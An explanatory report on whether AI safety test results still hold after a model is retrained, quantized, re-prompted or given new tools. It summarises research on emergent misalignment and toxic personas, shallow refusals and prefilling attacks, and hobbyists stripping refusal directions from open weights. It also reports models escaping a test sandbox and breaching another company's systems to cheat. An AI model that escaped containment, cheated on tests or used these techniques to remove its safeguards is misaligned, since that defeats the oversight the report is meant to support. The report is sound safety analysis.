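# Material Changes to an AI Model Between Capability Assessment and Release

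## What does a capability test establish, and what can change afterwards?

A capability assessment tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, such as by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks on its own. The companies that build the most advanced models usually run these tests before a major release, and many publish the results in a system card or model card. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of these companies. According to its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers with a published safety framework name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, then test whether a model has any of them. The results help developers decide whether to release the model.

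Developers usually keep changing a model after testing it. They may train it further, rewrite its instructions or make it cheaper to run, and somebody then has to judge whether the old results still hold. The *assessed model* is the exact version, with its settings, on which the tests ran. The *released model* is the version, with its settings, that users receive. A test result *carries over* when it still supports the same conclusion about the changed model. A *material change* is one large enough, by some stated criterion, that nobody should rely on the earlier results without new testing. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that criterion, and companies and lawmakers have chosen different ones.

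### What the tests run on

A large language model uses a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, to turn the text it receives into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers set the weights in two stages. *Pre-training* is the large initial run, in which the model learns to predict an enormous quantity of general text. *Post-training* is all the training after that. It includes fine-tuning, often on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called snapshots or checkpoints, and a test may run on any of these copies.

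A product combines the model's weights with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. It may also include a *scaffold*, software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act in many steps. Anthropic reports that its earlier Claude models needed a complex scaffold to play Pokémon, while Claude Fable 5 finished the game from raw screenshots. The same scaffold can also help one model more than another. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, giving them a file for notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's.

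The serving software runs the model's weights on the company's machines. It also sets how long the model may reason before answering, filters inputs and outputs, and sometimes chooses which model answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected outside testers. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. The user got a refusal or, in Anthropic's own apps, an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. Testers who wanted a score for Fable 5 therefore got a score for the whole product, which included a different model.

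A capability score therefore applies to a particular configuration of a model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes in the assessed configuration the weights, system prompt, decoding (the rule for picking each token), retrieval of outside documents, filters, caching and routing. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, and sells that version with an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Whether "the model" will help with a dangerous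 experiment depends on which of these products is meant.

The combination can vary between tests in one document. For Mythos 5.1, the experts who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier snapshot of a *helpful-only version*, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The automated tests for novel weapons ran on the final version. In a summary two pages earlier, Anthropic seems to say that all of these evaluations used the final snapshot, which would mislead a reader who stopped there. Similarly, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested resistance to adversarial prompts without its production safeguards, but tested behaviour towards teenagers with the protections for under-18s switched on. xAI ran every evaluation in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final release checkpoint", while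 the version it sold to software developers also had a fixed safety prompt and input filters.

There can be good reasons for each of these choices, but readers need to know about them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* under which developers would state, for each test, which model version they used, which safeguards were active, and whether that version was identical to the one users got. They warn that earlier snapshots may have substantially different, often weaker, capabilities.

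### Cannot, does not tend to, is not allowed to

Suppose a developer announces that a model "passed" its biology tests. That could mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A reassuring result could mean that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. *Capability* is what a model can do when testers try hard to draw it out, an effort called *elicitation* that can include better prompts, more attempts, useful tools and sometimes extra training. A finding that the model cannot do something is only as reliable as this effort. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, call such results a lower bound on the risk, because testers cannot always bring out everything a model can do. Testers prefer to use a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse, since a refusal hides whether the model could have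 answered. But this version is an imperfect stand-in for the model's full capability. Anthropic found that the one for Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed, and McCaslin and colleagues note that versions with safeguards sometimes score *higher* than versions without, which suggests that training a model not to refuse may make it less capable. The weights behind a capability finding can therefore differ from the released weights even if nobody changes the model after the test.

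A test result could mean that the model does not tend to do the dangerous thing. *Propensity* is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, such as whether it lies about having finished a task or goes beyond what the user authorised. Testers measure it by putting the ordinary version of the model in realistic situations and counting how often it behaves this way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno for CSIS, a Washington research institute, separates propensity from capability. A model may be dangerous because it follows a criminal's instructions, without misbehaving itself, while another may break rules in a clumsy attempt to be useful.

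Or it could mean that a *safeguard* stops the dangerous use. A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training or an output filter. Testers attack it by looking for a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past it. Here too a clean result is provisional, because people keep inventing new attacks. Refusal training fits both categories to some extent, because it builds a tendency to decline into the weights, and the developer then relies on that tendency as a safeguard.

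Which of these findings matters most depends on the basis for the release decision. Bowen and colleagues consider different combinations of capabilities and refusals. A model without dangerous capabilities may be safe to release even if it refuses harmful requests poorly. A model with dangerous capabilities that refuses reliably may be safe on the company's own servers, but the company should not release the weights, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. A model with dangerous capabilities and poor refusals needs stronger safeguards before any release.

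One change can invalidate one finding and leave the others standing. If a company switches off an output filter, the model's weights stay the same, so a finding that the model cannot design a pathogen still holds, but the company can no longer rely on a finding that the public cannot get dangerous answers out of the product. Giving the model new tools can cast doubt on the first finding even though the filter works as before. Behaviour can also vary with the system prompt. Without one, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, the company's chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of such requests without any change to the weights.

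The findings are not fully independent, though, because a filter that worked when the model had little information to leak may work less well once the model has learned more.

### Larch, a made-up release

A hypothetical model, Larch, will help distinguish the types of change. Its developer tests it in week 1 and plans to offer it through a chat site and to other companies for use in their software.

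The helpful-only version of Larch solves 31 of 100 problems in laboratory biology, using web search and a *reasoning budget* (the amount of text it may use before it must answer) of 16,000 tokens. The developer has decided beforehand that a score of 50 would require much stronger protections. In 1,000 simulated office tasks, the ordinary version exceeds its permissions 4 times. Hired attackers spend 200 hours trying to get past the safeguards and find one jailbreak, which the developer promises to fix. Larch goes on sale five weeks later, and its system card contains the numbers from week 1.

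| Week | What the developer does | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runs more reinforcement learning on programming and long tasks | The weights |
| 3 | Trains Larch to refuse the requests that got through in week 1 | The weights |
| 4 | Rewrites the system prompt | The instructions |
| 5 | Stores each weight in 8 bits where it used 16, to cut running costs (*quantization*) | The precision of the weights |
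| 5 | Trains a smaller model, Larch Mini, on Larch's outputs (*distillation*) | A second set of weights |
| 6 | Raises the reasoning budget to 64,000 tokens and adds a tool for running code; releases both models | The serving software and the scaffold |

Development usually follows roughly this order, though stages overlap and are sometimes repeated. Training comes first because the other steps depend on its result. There is little point in compressing a model's weights, or in training a smaller model to imitate the larger one, while those weights are still changing. Instructions, budgets and tools come late because they are quick to change, which is also why they keep changing after release.

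Developers make changes like the one in week 3 under pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal test of hacking skills had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Before releasing its next model, Astra, OpenAI changed the weights by training the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. It also changed the software around the model, adding protections against misuse and monitoring that can halt suspicious activity.

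The record of changes is less clear after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts later changes by layer: the model itself, the system around it (prompts, filters, routing, tools, reasoning budgets), and the surface where users access it, since a chat site and a programming interface may differ under one name. In one of its examples, the Chinese developer DeepSeek served a succession of different models under the name "deepseek-chat", with ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI also cautions in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores it published at launch.

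### Two ways for a rule to go wrong

Any rule about when to test again can fail by forcing a developer to retest a model that has not changed in any relevant way, or by letting the developer rely on old results for a model that has. McCaslin and colleagues refer to "excessive" and "insufficient" caution, and good evidence is supposed to guard against both.

Needless retesting uses up time, money and scarce expertise. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer study of a model near a threshold of concern took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turned up. Full simulations of an attack, with human volunteers, are so expensive that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. Two weeks of study for each of Larch's six changes would add twelve weeks to a six-week schedule. A single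 test at the end would take less time and money, but repairing any fault it found would change the model that had just been assessed. Testing can also be hazardous, as it was for Hugging Face.

Relying on stale results instead can leave a released model with inadequate protections. Suppose that Larch as released, with its extra training, longer reasoning and new tool, would solve 55 of the 100 biology problems. The public would then have a model above the developer's own threshold, with protections chosen for a model well below it and a system card that reports a score of 31. The developer could still add a filter or withdraw the model if Larch ran only on its own servers, but it could not recall copies of published weights.

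Someone also has to notice that a model has changed since it was tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic tied them to a fixed version that customers could request by name, and even some of its dangerous-capability figures were maximums across several internal snapshots. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in the safety document. The developer pays for an unnecessary retest, while the harm from a missed change falls largely on others, which is a reason to be somewhat wary of rules that developers write for themselves.

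*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update calls into question only the evidence whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Developers can often keep test questions, scoring methods and findings about unchanged components. After the new system prompt in week 4, Larch's developer could rerun the office tasks and the attacks on the safeguards but keep the biology score, because it came from a helpful-only version under the testers' own prompts. The paper also states that a fast release schedule "doesn't make evidence about an earlier model applicable by default".

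Selective retesting saves money only if the developer can tell, before running the tests, which findings a change has affected. This is at least tractable for a filter or a system prompt, because people can read what they altered. The extra training in week 2 made small changes to an enormous number of weights, which nobody can interpret by reading them.

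## Why can a small change to the weights have a large effect on behaviour?

A model's behaviour responds very strongly to some changes in its weights and hardly at all to others. Larch's developer could easily measure how far the extra training in week 2 moved the weights by subtracting the old weights from the new ones and computing the size of the difference. But even a tiny difference would not show that the results from week 1 carry over.

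### Two kinds of distance

Let θ₀ be the full list of weights in the assessed model, θ the list after a change, and Δ the difference θ − θ₀. The usual *weight distance* is the length of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a change of a given size counts the same in any weight.

*Behavioural distance* compares what the two models would write. For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities Q departs from another set P:

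KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)], summed over all answers y

In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) define a model's behavioural drift as the KL divergence between the original model and the changed one, averaged over a set of general prompts. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows when the changed model gives little probability to answers that the original makes likely.

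Divergence averaged over all prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose a change cuts a model's refusals of requests about pathogens from 99% to 1%, that such requests make up one prompt in 10,000, and that nothing else changes. Counting only whether the model refuses, the divergence on those prompts is about 4.5, which is very large, but the average over all prompts is 0.00045. The translation models that Yuan and colleagues trained had drifts between 0.05 and 0.32, so by comparison this model would look almost unchanged. Behavioural distance is therefore useful only when it is measured on prompts that would reveal the dangerous behaviour.

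A little calculus explains why direction matters as well as size. Let f be any single quantity a tester cares about, such as the log-probability that the model gives working instructions for making a toxin. For a small change,

f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + g · Δ = f(θ₀) + |g| · |Δ| · cos φ

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast f rises as each weight rises, and φ is the angle between g and Δ. Measuring the distance between the old and new weights gives |Δ| but not φ. In a model with 10 billion weights, a randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine with g of about 1 in 100,000 (one over the square root of the number of weights), so a change along g affects f about as much as a random change 100,000 times as long. Training changes are far from random because they follow the gradient of the training objective, and f changes whenever that gradient has a component along g.

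KL divergence has no first-order term, because it is zero at θ₀ and can never be negative. For a small change Δ to the weights, it is approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's answers are to each combination of weights. In a toy model with two weights and sensitivities of 100 and 0.01, moving the first weight by 0.1 produces a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the second by the same amount produces a divergence of 0.00005, so the effect on behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, is 10,000 times smaller.

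Two models can also differ from the original in behaviour by the same amount but in opposite ways. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on about 2.8 million pairs of translated sentences, and varied which weights the training could alter. One version used a low-rank adapter, a small trainable add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. Others trained only certain layers.

| What the training could alter | Drift (KL) | Change in translation score | Change in general skills |
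|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | 0.11 | −6.3 | −7.7 |
| Bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −10.0 | −3.1 |
| Bottom 4 and top 8 layers | 0.12 | +3.3 | +0.1 |

The drift is nearly the same in each row, yet one model became a better translator and two became worse. (The translation scores are for translating out of four chosen languages; the general skills are mathematics, programming and reasoning.)

A more practical criterion starts from the behaviour one cares about. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in a behaviour's score that exceeds a chosen threshold. In its invented example, a medical assistant tells people with urgent symptoms to call for help 85% of the time. The rate is 90% after fine-tuning and 20% after a new prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. With a threshold of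 10 percentage points, only the new prompt causes a behavioural shift, although it doesn't change the weights.

### A few weights, or a few directions

Some weights matter far more than others. Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in the extreme case, deleting a single weight, called a *super weight*, could wreck a language model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by setting the weights at the published positions to zero. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, perplexity (roughly the number of next tokens among which a model is undecided) rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The model's score on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a multiple-choice test would have badly understated the damage.

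The same collapse in perplexity occurred in all five models for which Subramanian and colleagues had published super weight positions. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights they could find, with no measurable effect, so size alone is not enough to identify a super weight.

I would not lean too heavily on this for ordinary training, however.

Deleting a weight is a more drastic change than adjusting it slightly, and Subramanian and colleagues argue that training tends to leave super weights nearly unchanged because the model is so sensitive to them. The effect of training still depends on which weights it changes. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights in the smaller OLMo-1B, its accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the layers that contain most of the large ones raised accuracy to 64%.

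Safety behaviour can also depend on a small part of what a model computes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which researchers treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that movement along a single direction in this space influences whether a model refuses. Hobbyists now remove refusals from open models by locating this direction and subtracting it from the weights.

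Refusal depends on more than this direction, though. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, compared the internal structure of 14 open models with their answers to harmful requests, and found that the structure predicted compliance only moderately well. One fine-tuned model kept the structure almost intact but still complied with nearly every harmful request, so a developer who inspects the activations still has to test the answers.

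### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the answer contains a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaw or any wish to do harm. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, ranging from misogyny to an intention to destroy humanity. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure answers did not produce it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives rates of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 but only 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

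Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the weights that would produce emergent misalignment, using a low-rank adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible. In a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, full training can set 70 million numbers independently. A rank-1 adapter adds only the product of one column and one row, which takes 19,000 numbers. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes the configuration that produced emergent misalignment as one such adapter, on one matrix in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice.

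The direction for misalignment also seemed to form abruptly, within a narrow window of training steps, according to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the result. If this is general, two snapshots saved a short time apart could behave quite differently, and a developer's tests of the earlier one might not apply to the later one.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers, each set covering one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Every set produced broad misalignment. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the original model listed freelance work first, while the version trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

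To see what had changed inside the fine-tuned models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most, steered the model along each one's direction, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them.

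Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains, and that villains are more likely to write insecure code. Training can therefore easily fit the examples by making the model act more like a villain, which also brings out the villain's other behaviour. In terms of the formula above, the gradient for writing insecure code overlaps with the gradient for being a villain.

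The misalignment could be reversed with few training examples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0%. Wang and colleagues' summary table gives the number as 200, which is still small compared with the original 6,000. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%, though on a wider set of tests some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps.

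Later work has confirmed the basic effect but raised doubts about how abruptly it begins and how easily it can be reversed. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and could push aligned models to misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering single features. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to cure it, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid cure largely disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. They also saw one sudden turn in the rank-1 adapter, around step 200, but such turns did not consistently coincide with misaligned answers. The evidence for an abrupt onset is therefore weaker than the evidence for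 the misalignment itself.

Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that the structure of a weight update matters more than its size. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code in two ways. Training with low-rank adapters made 3.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning, which can alter every weight. A rank-1 adapter gave the highest rate, 10.4%, although full fine-tuning had moved the model's activations about 1.75 times as far. They then penalised full fine-tuning for moving the weights away from their starting point. Even the heaviest penalty, which eliminated the model's tendency to write insecure code, left broad misalignment at about 1%.

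Their explanation is that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a solution specific to insecure code, while a small adapter has to rely on the villainous persona already in the model. Full fine-tuning is still not safe, since training on bad medical advice this way produced about 22% misaligned answers. The adapter result was also inconsistent, as it did not appear in one of five training runs and the 7- and 14-billion-weight models showed no peak at rank 1.

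In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared only once 75% of the code examples, or 25% of the health advice examples, were bad, and few companies would knowingly train on that many. The toxic persona feature was already more active with 5% bad examples, though the tests still showed no misalignment. Reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, is a more plausible route to misalignment in ordinary post-training. Drake and Eberstadt, and Rao and colleagues, used models from 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to those in a current frontier model.

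A developer who reran only the refusal tests could miss emergent misalignment entirely. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal of it on a standard jailbreak benchmark, because an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions and treats harmful questions much as before. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a low overall misalignment rate can conceal large shifts in particular behaviours. For Larch, this would cast doubt on the figure of 4 breaches of permission in 1,000 office tasks, since emergent misalignment affects what a model tends to do far more than what it can do.

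### The first few words of a refusal

Each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training was "shallow", meaning, in Rao and colleagues' summary, that it mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer.

Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "I can't" 98% of the time and with "Sure" 2% of the time, and always continues as it began. It then complies with 2% of harmful requests. If further training on harmless, helpful answers raises the chance of "Sure" to 50%, the model complies with half of all harmful requests, although the training added no new knowledge. The KL divergence for the whole answer is about 0.6, or 0.0012 per token over a 500-token answer, so a developer who tracked average drift per token would see almost no change.

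Shallow refusals also explain why an old trick called prefilling works, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. They fit with earlier research, cited by Drake and Eberstadt, in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data weakened safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues studied the models of their day, and developers may since have trained refusals to last further into an answer. But refusals still come early. When Messenger sorted answers for the 2026 study, looking for refusal phrases near the beginning was enough.

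### Small gains over long tasks

Sometimes the model's behaviour changes only slightly at each step, but the effect compounds over a long task. If a task such as a long computer intrusion takes 100 steps, and any mistake makes the attempt fail, a model that gets each step right with independent probability p succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% therefore raises the chance of success from about 37% to about 61%.

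Raising a model's accuracy per step by half a percentage point, from 99% to 99.5%, can turn a task it usually fails into one it usually completes. If the chance of error at each step is ε, the chance of completing n steps is roughly e^(−nε), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can finish at any given level of reliability. The model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 steps at 99.5%.

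A test of single steps would probably miss the improvement. On 200 questions, the older model would make two mistakes on average and the newer one would make one, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase.

In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others, and one impossible step keeps the success rate at zero however reliable the rest become. Models can also notice mistakes and go back to fix them, which weakens the assumption that every error is fatal. But getting better at this can cause the same jump in success rate. A model that errs on 1% of steps and learns to fix half of its errors in time is effectively 99.5% reliable per step. Larch's training on long tasks in week 2 could well teach it to do this.

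### How much usually survives

Most fine-tuning has less dramatic effects. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, the models trained on secure code or good medical advice gave misaligned answers about 1% of the time or less. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports that training randomly chosen sets of weights left a model close to its original behaviour, as expected from the argument about random directions.

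Reinforcement learning seems to preserve a model's existing abilities especially well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, dozens of times with reinforcement learning and dozens of times with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. Both methods improved the new skill to similar levels, but reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning removed a good deal of what the model could do before.

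In a made-up example, a model gives answer A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own correct answers, so the model moves towards giving A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to be always right, this reweighting is the closest to the original model. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.51. If a supervised data set happens to contain only answer B, the model has to move to giving B every time, which is a divergence of 1.61.

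They also tested which measurements predict forgetting. In a toy image-recognition task, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for between 34% and 58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52, or about a quarter of the variation, though reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Change in behaviour predicts forgetting better than change in the weights does, but only roughly.

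One popular argument that reinforcement learning changes a model only gently has been refuted. In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning alters only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the number format used in training, which rounded away the smallest updates. When they repeated the training at higher precision, the model performed just as well, and the changes were no longer confined to a small share of the weights.

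Some training methods damage a model's existing skills. When Yuan and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights on translation, its average score for general skills fell from 42.2 to 4.4.

The more serious limitation for a capability assessment is that these studies measure forgetting, while an assessor mostly worries about what a model has gained. Shenfeld and colleagues' models gained their new skills with very little drift. Larch's week of reinforcement learning on programming and long tasks could make it considerably better at breaking into computers, while leaving its general knowledge, and even its average behaviour, almost unchanged from week 1.

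## Does further reinforcement learning void earlier results?

Further reinforcement learning usually voids some earlier results. It can make a model much better at difficult tasks within days. It can also change how the model treats users while scores on the developer's usual tests still look good. How many results it voids depends on what the training rewards and how hard the original testers worked to bring out the model's abilities.

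### How the training works

One of the most detailed public accounts concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a model fresh from pre-training and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. They repeated these steps 10,400 times:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
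2. A program scores every answer. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The training software compares each answer with the others to the same question. An answer with reward r gets an *advantage* of (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the answers with positive advantages and less likely to write the others. A cap limits the size of each adjustment.

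If the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9, so training reinforces correct answers most strongly when they are still rare. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The method includes a small penalty for KL divergence from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced that reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's drift from its starting point but not stop it.

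R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On another set of mathematics problems, its accuracy soon levelled off at 90–95% on the easy ones and climbed from about 55% to 90% on the hardest. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as it learned to review its own work. Some of the gain in score came in a jump at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, giving the model more room to reason.

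The reinforcement learning took 512 processors a little over eight days, or about 101,000 processor-hours. That is about 4% of the 2,664,000 hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pre-training the underlying model. It took so little time because pre-training had already taught the model most of what it needed. As Guo and colleagues point out, the model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning only had to make the good ones more frequent, and nobody had to write them out by hand.

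### Gains in models that were already good

R1-Zero began as a raw text predictor, so its rise is probably larger than what a further week of training would produce in a model like Larch, which has already had post-training. Three studies from autumn 2026 give a better idea, at least for programming.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model already competent at programming, for one pass through 1,700 tasks, updating only a low-rank adapter. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut working parts out of open-source programs and trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 to rebuild them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for 80 steps on 512 tasks. It did this once on the original tasks and once after an audit to remove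 tasks that marked correct solutions as wrong.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | DeepSWE (adding features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work, including security) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-Marathon (building whole systems) | 5% | 25% |
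| MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSWE | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, audited tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 53.8% | 56.2% |

The largest gain in the table is the least certain, because SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks and the model went from solving one to solving five. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark only once. Still, the improvement remained statistically significant (p = 0.004) when they pooled the benchmarks released after they had collected their training data.

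The results for Qwen3.5-9B suggest that the amount of training does not predict the size of the gain. Both runs used the same number of steps and tasks, and the tasks were about equally difficult, but only the audited set improved the model on SWE-bench Pro. Gains can also arrive early. MiMo-V2.5 rose from 35.0% to 44.7% on 200 programming tasks that Ye and colleagues kept out of the training, and at every check from step 40 onwards it was roughly 8 to 10 points above its starting score. A snapshot from the first days of a training run may therefore poorly represent one taken a little later.

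Mehta and colleagues also found that before training, the model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The model would miss one requirement or break something that used to work. After training, it checked its work against the whole specification and finished in fewer steps (a median of 98, down from 150). This fits the earlier calculation for long tasks, in which small gains in reliability add up.

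These were programming benchmarks, but a developer can't safely assume that training on programming would leave a biology result unchanged. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved models' performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work from their own group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

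A further round of reinforcement learning may add little where earlier rounds have already produced most of the gains. The last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, rewarded general helpfulness as well as correct reasoning. It raised the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8% and the score on doctoral-level science questions from 71.2% to 71.5%, but raised the score on a test of which answers people would prefer from 75.6% to 92.3%. Guo and colleagues describe the gains in code and mathematics as marginal, which seems a slight understatement, given that the model's rating in programming contests rose from 1,746 to 2,029.

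### Was the ability there all along?

Many researchers doubt that this kind of reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given very many. The original models also already sometimes wrote the reasoning that the trained models used.

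A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. The original model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 60% but reduces the rate on B to zero by narrowing the model's range of approaches. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 200 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model never solves B.

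The training method itself gives some reason to believe the objection. When every attempt at a question fails, a pass-or-fail reward teaches the model nothing. Mehta and colleagues calculate that if a model succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts per question, 66% of the groups carry no signal. If it never succeeds, none of them do. (They gave partial credit to get around this.)

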